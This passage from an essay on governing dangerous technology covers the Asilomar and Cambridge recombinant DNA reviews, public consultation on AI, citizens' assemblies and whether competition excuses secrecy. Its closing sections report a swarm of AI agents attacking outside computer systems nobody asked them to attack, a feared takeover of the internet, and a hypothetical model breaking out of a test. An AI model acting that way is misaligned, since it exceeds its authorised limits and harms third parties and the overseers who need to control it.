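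The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, points out that a downloadable model's safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use the model without being monitored. Konwinski's July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that misuse is a real risk but calls for many more researchers outside a few private companies to work on the most advanced models. "Safety is error correction," the essay argues, much as Kantrowitz did. That is a good reason to give independent researchers access, and perhaps to fund the shared research centre Konwinski proposes, but a weaker reason to give everyone the same access, since most people who download a model will not be looking for its errors.

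### Publishing the warning without the technology

An AI company could report that its model gives expert-level help with a dangerous task but withhold the model and its answers. The NSABB initially recommended a similar approach for the altered H5N1 viruses. The public would have learned that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, the most important fact for pandemic planning.

Deciding whether to publish is harder when people need the details to respond. In 2012 the NSABB said there was a "critical need" for a secure way to share sensitive findings with health officials who had a legitimate reason to see them, and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, a journal must either publish the details or withhold them from almost everyone.

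Sometimes a warning contains the information an attacker needs. The French estimate in 1939 showed that fission might be dangerous by showing that a chain reaction might work, which governments needed to know before they would pay for research on it. Mirror life, by contrast, would take years of difficult work to create even after someone understood the danger. Publishing a warning is safest when the danger is this hard to create, or when defenders can act faster than attackers. In most of these cases, the risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold methods but not to hide that something is dangerous.

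### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would show where attackers got their knowledge. Park and colleagues were able to examine Germany's decision about graphite because American forces had captured hundreds of the German programme's papers. Investigators could similarly use seized computers and court records to work out which published findings offenders used, and whether the offenders could have found the same information elsewhere. This would leave out attackers who were never caught.

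Researchers would also need to know what defenders did with a finding. For the H5N1 papers, they could count how often surveillance laboratories flagged a strain because it had a genetic change described in the papers, and check whether doing so changed anyone's decision about vaccines or infected poultry.

Experiments are possible where the stakes are low. A body that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws could randomly assign minor flaws to a shorter or longer delay before publication, then compare the number of successful attacks on each group. For downloadable AI models, researchers could check whether a particular kind of fraud rises after a release, and whether it rises more in languages the model writes well.

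Researchers can't test this with a pandemic virus, but they could give some trained biologists a full paper and others a redacted version, then ask both groups to complete a related but harmless task. If the full paper made little difference, it would probably make little difference to an attacker of similar skill. The researchers could then give both versions to people who design vaccines or run disease surveillance, and see how much the missing details slow this work.

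## Can the public judge technical risks?

Public control makes sense only if citizens, or the people who decide for them, can assess technical evidence. The debate over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, allows a fairly direct comparison of expert and lay judgement. In the mid-1970s, a meeting of experts and a board of local residents each had to decide whether this research was safe enough to continue. They reached their decisions within two years of each other.

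### Asilomar

Paul Berg's abandoned plan to put virus DNA into a gut bacterium made other biologists wonder what else might go wrong. In July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. The request was not legally binding, but researchers generally followed it.

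The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) traces the controversy to their shared belief that scientists had a right to regulate themselves. The organisers invited journalists and a few lawyers, but hardly anyone who could speak for laboratory technicians or people living near the laboratories.

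The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept most ethical and political questions off the agenda. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists who took part recalls that many of the leaders met again 25 years later and agreed that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately limited it to safety.

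The discussion at Asilomar left out the genetic alteration of people, which had worried some young scientists from the start. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg presented his plan. About 80 people argued over the ethics until midnight, although Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Biological weapons also got little attention at Asilomar. Cobb thinks Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, would have helped the participants understand that threat better if he had been there.

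The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. They would do the mildest experiments on an ordinary bench and riskier ones in closed laboratories, and would put off the most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* explains another of their rules, "biological containment", which required strains of bacteria so weak that they would die almost at once outside a test tube. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

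Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium on recombinant DNA research and scientists alone had lifted it. In his view, they were making public policy in private. That doesn't mean the policy was bad. Decades of work with recombinant DNA have caused no known outbreak, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years, so the experts probably overestimated the danger, if anything. Kennedy's criticism is stronger when applied to the agenda, because people who wanted to use the technique had decided which of its consequences were worth discussing.

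### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University planned to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier experiments that the NIH would allow. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on whether the city should allow the experiments too. The city council then asked for a pause, and the city manager appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

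None of the board's members worked with recombinant DNA. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who was also a nurse, a structural engineer, a community activist and a physician. They met in public twice a week that autumn and spent more than 100 hours on the subject. Scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained their plans, and at one session researchers on each side argued their case to the board as if it were a jury.

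In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additional safeguards. According to Issues in Science and Technology, residents wanted a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, neither of which the NIH required. The council passed an ordinance in February. It covered everyone who did such work in the city, including companies, so the lay board helped close a gap in the experts' rules.

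Many scientists hated this attention. Distillations quotes James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, as calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Berg wrote to a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him. Other cities and states took up the issue. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed after biologists lobbied hard against it, and Kennedy's bill for a national commission failed in Congress.

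Public review delayed the riskier experiments in Cambridge by about seven months. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. *Issues in Science and Technology* partly credits public participation for this, because it built trust. That may be right, but companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. It is safer to conclude only that the ordinance didn't drive the industry away.

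The Cambridge board is good evidence that a small lay group can understand a technical dispute if it has enough time and hears from both sides. It is weaker evidence that lay people can correct experts, because the board mostly agreed with them about the danger. The city manager also chose its members individually, and one was a doctor who knew about infectious diseases, so a randomly selected group might have done worse.

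### GM Nation

In 2003, the British government paid for a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. An independent board ran the debate, called *GM Nation?*, over six weeks that summer. Up to 20,000 people attended about 675 meetings, and about 37,000 returned a questionnaire. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

Anyone could take part in the British debate on GM food, and people with strong opinions had the most reason to. The 37,000 questionnaires came from fewer than one in a thousand British adults. After the debate, other researchers surveyed a representative sample of about 1,360 people and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and many of the rest had no firm view. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the debate clearly made the public look more hostile to GM food than it was.

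The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who were not active in the controversy and had them meet twice in small groups, with two weeks in between to learn about the subject. They began with less settled opinions. As they learned more, they accepted that GM crops might have some benefits, for instance in medicine or for poor countries, but became more worried about the risks. So the open meetings probably showed which way the public leaned but exaggerated how strongly people felt.

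In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize, relying mainly on the results of field trials. Many participants in the debate felt that ministers had ignored them. Bayer, which owned the maize, then abandoned it because of the conditions attached to the approval, so opponents got the outcome they wanted for reasons largely unrelated to the debate.

### Consulting the public about AI

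AI companies have consulted far more people than Cambridge did, but have given them much less power. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reviewed several of these exercises in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026. In one of them, held in 2023, Anthropic asked Americans to propose rules for Claude and vote on them online, without meeting or hearing from witnesses. A model trained on their rules was less biased in some respects than one trained on the company's own. Anthropic later used an AI interviewer to ask almost 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they hoped to do with AI. But a small internal team, with help from some outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

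Meta has come closer to real deliberation, though it was free to ignore the results. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta then held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. In the first, in 2023, participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should behave. Most thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to act like a human as long as users knew what it was. Stanford researchers questioned the participants before and after the forum and found fairly small changes in their general attitudes to AI.

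These companies may be unusually willing to consult outsiders. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. It found that firms consult outsiders mainly to please customers and comply with the law. Most of the 130 came from an online panel, so the sample may not represent the industry.

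In March 2024 Taiwan's government brought together 447 people online to discuss what to do about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The participants talked in groups of about ten and broadly supported making platforms verify who was advertising. Within months the legislature passed a law requiring this. The participants' recommendations had no legal force, but elected politicians could adopt them and compel the platforms to comply, which no company forum can do.

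### What an opinion poll can't show

Opinion polls avoid the self-selection that spoiled *GM Nation?*, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites two more polls. In one, 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In the other, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development."

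Austin concludes that officials are substituting their own preferences for the will of the people. The polls show that very few Americans want AI to move faster, but not what the 64% would do about it. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about extinction, a nephew who can't find work as a programmer, or a noisy data centre nearby, and these concerns call for quite different laws. The question about a pause also combined AI development with construction, so the answers don't identify people who cared about only one of them.

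An ordinary poll also can't show what people would think after hearing the best arguments against their opinion. A respondent who supports a slowdown in answer to a single question has not had to consider whether it should cover medical research, or whether it should continue if China refuses to join. After considering such questions, some would change their minds and others would become more certain, as many of the 77 recruits to the GM debate did. A larger sample would only measure the same quick judgements more precisely.

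### The sceptical case

The philosopher Jason Brennan gives one of the best-known arguments against trusting voters in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote has almost no chance of changing the result of a national election, so voters have little reason to learn about the issues and face no penalty for voting on prejudice. Brennan compares them to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The man could fairly object to being punished, and Brennan thinks people have a similar complaint when ignorant voters decide how everyone will live. He is open to giving better-informed citizens more political power. He also doubts that discussion would help much, because in many studies it has hardened people's views or let confident speakers take over.

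People can also fear the wrong things. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth, well below cars and surgery. The public had similar fears about recombinant DNA. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes the *New York Times* in 1975 linking it to old fantasies about creating "armies of obedient slaves", although the researchers were working with bacteria. Even after the Cambridge ordinance passed, Vellucci asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether two strange creatures reported in New England were connected to the experiments.

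Organised groups can exploit ignorance and fear by sending supporters to open meetings and paying for advertising before a referendum. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman warns that political groups now use AI to draft ballot initiatives, collect signatures and persuade voters. A citizens' assembly is harder to flood with supporters, but whoever runs it can still choose sympathetic witnesses or write a slanted briefing. An AI company that paid for an assembly on AI would have an obvious reason to do either.

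These are serious objections to a referendum on a complicated safety rule, but much weaker ones to something like the Cambridge board. Brennan argues that voters stay ignorant because a single vote doesn't matter, but each member of an eight-person board matters a great deal and can see why the details are worth learning. His own example also supports the other side, because courts trust juries of ordinary people who have to sit through the evidence. Himmelreich's complaint that participation takes too much time is also weaker when a few people are paid to do the work for everyone else.

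Special interests can also sway experts. The biologists who lobbied New York's governor were an organised interest group with careers at stake, so they weren't neutral despite their expertise, though they may have been right about the bill.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A microbiologist can estimate the chance that a weakened bacterium will survive in someone's gut, say, one in a million for each experiment. She can't determine from her training whether the people of Cambridge should accept that chance in return for cheaper insulin. That depends on how much they value the insulin, who will get it, and how they feel about a risk they did not choose. A statement in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) drew the political conclusion that "those at risk must be involved in making the choice." It distinguished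 dangers that affect only laboratory staff from those that affect the wider public.

Slovic's studies support this distinction better than the ranking suggests. The people surveyed estimated that nuclear power caused very few deaths in an average year, but they ranked it first because they dreaded a possible disaster. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. So the groups disagreed less about how many people nuclear power normally killed than about whether a small chance of a catastrophe is worse than a steady toll of accidents, and experts have no special authority on that question.

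Lay people can make such judgements about AI too, without knowing how to build a neural network. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester, considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave more weight to explanations.

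*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, uses a similar division to give assemblies a limited job. Assemblies would decide in advance what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and would later review whether institutions had behaved properly. Specialists would work out what caused an accident, since that takes speed and expertise and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand.

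The division between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it is useful but imprecise. Whoever estimates a risk has to decide which harms to count, and the experts at Asilomar hardly counted weapons. The decision to accept a risk also depends on the estimate, and AI experts disagree far more about the risks of AI than microbiologists eventually did about those of recombinant DNA. Tang (2026) reports in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Other researchers think the chance is close to zero.

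When experts disagree about a technical risk, the members of an assembly could still decide what developers should have to prove in the meantime, which is a question about who should bear the risk of a mistake. They can't settle the experts' dispute by voting, but they could ask each witness who pays them and which of their earlier predictions came true, as people do when they choose between two doctors.

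### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious recent proposal is *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore, who teaches at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. It follows promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give independent evaluators much the same access to their systems as employees have. Landemore and Tang point out that the companies would still choose the evaluators and define the danger levels. A rival company or government therefore has little reason to trust the evaluators' reports. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which everyone would rather cooperate if they could be sure the others would too. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments, so that all sides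 can trust it.

The idea has developed over several years. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already proposed using random selection to govern AI. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested that an assembly drawn from all over the world could join or replace OpenAI's appointed board. That assembly would have had real power over OpenAI, whereas a global assembly not tied to one company would deal with all of them but have no direct power over any.

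Selecting members for a global citizens' assembly is feasible. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world, recruited several people near each one, and drew 100 members from that pool. The assembly presented its conclusions at the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a more lasting version was being set up, again starting with climate.

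But the most powerful countries might not accept the membership that a fair lottery would produce. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. American politicians would probably not let such an assembly set the pace of an industry in which their country leads. The Chinese members might be afraid to disagree with their government, and even if they weren't, Americans might suspect that they were. The assembly would therefore need secret ballots and protection for its members, and even then it might not reassure governments as intended.

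Choosing participants by lottery doesn't remove self-selection. Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages to find 447 participants, and only a small fraction of the people who received one volunteered. Organisers can balance volunteers by age, sex and region, but not easily by how much they already care about AI.

The assembly would also need a specific question to decide. In a Japanese television interview, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport ranging from bicycles to rockets (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026). Tang thought safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems beyond our understanding should go to known safe uses instead. This distinction is sensible, but it means that a single vote on "the pace of AI" would be too crude. Members would have to say which systems should slow down and what evidence would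 let them speed up again. They could then leave the testing to evaluators appointed by the assembly rather than by the companies.

Under Landemore and Tang's proposal, compliance would be voluntary. They expect players to keep their promises if they can see the others keeping theirs. In August 2026 Landemore had described a broader consultation that would start with an online survey through the companies' own chatbots and end with a global assembly. She compared the constitution it would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. Countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. That might worry a small country, but it is hard to see who would cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

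Decades may also be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. A company that wanted to obey could also get into trouble with its own government. Austin reports that in September 2026 President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against AI companies that tried to slow development. An assembly could give politicians a reason to change that policy, or voters a reason to replace them, but it couldn't protect a company in the meantime. Tang wrote the same month that breaking the deadlock "takes shared rules, not just each company's conscience", and drew a comparison with the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. An assembly's verdict would become such a rule only when governments adopted it, and if Farrell and Han are right in *AI and Democratic Publics*, they probably wouldn't do so without organised pressure.

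### Testing lay panels

Researchers could learn a lot by putting the same question about AI to ten panels instead of one, with members selected in the same way and given the same evidence, but with different facilitators. If nine panels reached similar conclusions, the result would probably reflect what informed citizens think, but if they split five to five, it would depend heavily on who took part. Giving some panels briefings from AI companies and others briefings from the companies' critics would also show how easily an organiser can influence the outcome.

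Researchers could test whether lay people can estimate risks by asking citizen panels and experts to predict things that will become known within a year, such as whether a new AI model will pass a particular test of hacking ability. Panels that predict badly might still be fit to decide which risks to accept. Forecasts cannot test that judgment, but researchers could check whether a new random sample of citizens agrees with a panel's reasons, and whether the panel's own members still agree with them a year later.

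Only a developer can test whether it will obey a panel's decision. It could promise in advance, in a legally enforceable contract, to follow the panel's decision on one limited matter, such as whether to release a certain model for anyone to download. The promise would mean most if the panel then rejected something profitable.

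## Does competition excuse secrecy or a refusal of oversight?

Many builders accept that they would owe the public openness or oversight if they had no rivals. But they argue that if they disclose their work or wait for permission, someone worse will build the technology first. This argument depends on three claims: that the rival would build the technology anyway, that the rival would do more harm with it, and that their own restraint would not change the rival's conduct.

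Even if all three are true, competition is a better excuse for withholding methods than for refusing confidential oversight. A rival can copy a training method that a company publishes, but it learns nothing from an inspector who keeps the company's secrets. The main burden of confidential oversight is the time it takes the builder.

### Three claims about the rival

Builders have often been wrong about what their rivals would do. Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared a German one, long after the Germans had given up on theirs. Rivals hide their work, so a builder has to guess how far along they are, and a frightening guess makes it easier to raise money.

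A rival's progress can also depend on the leader's. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. Soviet physicists would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American project also gave them a reason to hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead in AI "also accelerates the field". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Still, the claim that rivals would continue anyway is mostly true of AI today. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on.

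Whether a rival would do more harm depends on who it is. Amodei's main worry is authoritarian states. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum essay, explains that AI might be especially dangerous in their hands because it could replace the workers, soldiers and informers dictators have always needed. The claim that a rival would do more harm is much weaker between two American companies under the same laws. The rival's identity also matters less if the danger is losing control of the system, since an uncontrollable system threatens everyone, whoever built it.

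Even a builder that is more careful than its rivals can make things worse by competing. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it works at its own speed, and its only rival has a 20% chance. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 20%. If it stays in, both companies hurry, which adds ten percentage points to each one's risk. If each is equally likely to win, the total risk is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%, so the careful company should drop out even though its rival is twice as dangerous. If hurrying added only two points, the total would be 17%, and it should stay in. A company that justifies competing on the grounds that it is more careful therefore needs an honest estimate of how much its presence speeds up the race.

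### Restraint and trust

The third claim, that restraint won't change the rival's conduct, is partly a question about incentives. Suppose two sides must each choose whether to pace themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each side's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other side paces | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other side paces, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is greater than two thirds. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to race or pace should therefore race, although both would be better off if both paced.

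Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare instead. Landemore and Tang compared the AI race to a stag hunt when they proposed their global assembly. They conclude that the two sides need assurance about each other more than they need a world government to coerce them.

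Openness helps in a stag hunt because it lets each side see that the other is holding back. If inspections raise the chance that the other side paces itself from 50% to 90%, the value of pacing rises from 2 to 3.6, while the value of racing rises only from 2.5 to 2.9. Each side only has to show that it is keeping to the agreed pace, not publish its technology.

Now suppose that racing alone scores 5 points instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up with 2 points when they could have had 4. Inspections alone don't solve this problem, because even a side that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 points by racing and only 4 by pacing. Someone has to change the payoffs. A two-point penalty for racing alone would bring the 5 back down to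 3 and turn the game into a stag hunt again. If the two sides will face the same choice many times, the threat of retaliation can also deter racing, as long as each can see what the other did. That threat is weak if the first side to win will be too powerful to punish.

Which game describes AI competition depends largely on how dangerous the players think AI is. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Someone who believes that will see a prisoner's dilemma, but someone who thinks the winner may well lose control of its own system will value racing alone much less. Good public evidence about the risks could therefore change a rival's conduct without any treaty, by convincing the rival that the prize is worth less than it thought.

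The size of the sacrifice matters too. Suppose each side slows down only a little, so that joint restraint is worth 3.5 and pacing while the other side races is worth 1.5. If p is the chance that the other side also paces, pacing is worth 1.5 + 2p, which beats racing once p exceeds one half. A builder may therefore be able to accept a modest delay even if stopping would be too great a sacrifice.

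### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr worked on this problem as a consultant to the scientists building the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos. By 1944 he was convinced that no country could keep the bomb to itself for long, and that the Soviet Union would start an arms race if its allies built one in secret. He wanted the American and British governments to tell Stalin that the project existed, without explaining how to make a bomb, and to propose international control. He thought they should do this before the weapon worked, so that the offer would look like a sign of trust rather than a threat.

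Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944, and the conversation went badly. President Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August. But in September the two leaders rejected telling the world about the project, and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill saw the secret as an advantage that Britain and the United States should keep as long as they could.

Soviet spies had been reporting on the atomic bomb project for years, so the United States and Britain had already lost much of the advantage of secrecy. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, Stalin showed little surprise. Telling him earlier would therefore have given away less than Churchill feared.

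Bohr's plan might well have failed anyway. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet government wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and it rejected both the intrusive inspections and the loss of its veto over punishments. Each side was asking the other to accept limits alone for a while. In June 1950, about two weeks before the Korean War began, Bohr made his case publicly in a letter to the United Nations. He called for an "open world" in which countries would have free access to information about one another.

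Governments eventually achieved some of what Bohr wanted with much less openness than he asked for. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972 the two superpowers limited their long-range missiles and promised not to interfere with the satellites used to count them. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 shorter-range missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory. The inspectors could check what left the factory without learning how the missiles were made.

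The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The comparison isn't quite fair, since vials are easier to hide than missiles, but it suggests that rivals get little assurance from a promise they can't check. Verification also has limits. The United States believed it had detected Russia building a missile forbidden by the 1987 treaty and accused it of cheating, but couldn't make it stop, and left the treaty in 2019.

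AI is easier to hide than a missile but harder to hide than a vial. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, but the data centres that train the largest models are big, expensive and use a lot of electricity.

### The calls to pace AI

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That is a reasonable choice for a company that expects its rivals to race. But the promise had also been a signal to those rivals, and withdrawing it gave them less reason to expect restraint from anyone.

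In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve too fast for people to understand or control. According to the statement, every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people with the most influence over the pace of AI development were saying they couldn't safely change it alone.

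On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

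1. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic promised to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should slow down, and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." A second Axios report, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), says that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

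The leaders would say this if they were in a stag hunt, but so would a company that hoped the others would slow down while it raced. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public that year while it worked on safety. Amodei's motives are a reason not to rely on his company's voluntary promises, though they don't show whether his plan is good.

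Karpf's more important objection is to Amodei's comparison between evaluators and supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors can change a bank's behaviour because the government can punish the bank. Evaluators without that power behind them can reveal that a company is racing, which may be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for laws that would require testing and evaluators and let the government block dangerous models.

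The voluntary steps so far are small. Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop the next one, and has delayed one large training run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These are rough estimates from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that Anthropic has not given up much of its lead.

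### The objection about China

The main objection to binding rules was that China would win. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in Chinese state media, Qi (2026) cites House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Chinese state media called the slowdown an American strategy to contain China.

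The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei wrote that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep advanced chips from China. If an agreement froze the American lead, joint restraint might be worth only 2.5 to China instead of 4. Racing alone would still be worth 3 and mutual racing 2, so China would then do better by racing whatever the Americans did. An agreement that both sides would keep probably has to give the side that is behind something in return for staying behind, such as a share of the benefits.

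The size of the American lead limits how much the objection can excuse. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, Abu Baker argues that American companies could slow down for a month without losing their lead. A reply notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, reached a score on one index that an American model had first exceeded six months earlier, on 23 April. On those figures, American companies could probably spend an extra month on testing and stay ahead, but not if they slowed down for several years.

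Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He prefers a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

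Part of their disagreement is about the third claim, whether American restraint would change Chinese conduct. Lifland's plan would test this but would give up some of the lead. There is little evidence so far. In mid-September both governments dismissed the calls for a slowdown, but by the end of the month they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The channel does not slow AI development, but it shows that the two governments can cooperate on AI safety while they compete.

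### Duties that survive competition

A builder owes people the truth about the risks it imposes on them, whatever its rivals do. If a company's model breaks out of a test, the people it could harm are no safer even when a Chinese company has a similar model. Disclosing the breakout will rarely help a rival much, and when it would, the company can still give the details to a regulator. The company must also be honest about Chinese progress, because exaggerating it to avoid regulation misleads the public about the competition the company uses as an excuse.

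Builders should usually share safety methods as well. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* gives the example of a better way to detect deceptive answers. A country that published it would keep its lead in building powerful models, while its rivals would become less likely to lose control of theirs. The essay acknowledges that some methods make models both safer and more capable, and proposes withholding the most useful details or accepting a small disadvantage. But its claim that sharing has no strategic downside is too confident, because a method that makes AI reliably obedient would also help a dictator.

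Competition is no excuse for opposing rules that bind everyone. A company that says it can't slow down because its competitors won't has made a good argument for a law that slows them all. If it then lobbies against any such law, it is hard to believe that competition was its reason for not slowing down. Anthropic does better on this point than its critics sometimes allow. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but a country can offer to accept limits if its rivals do too, by proposing a treaty with inspections.

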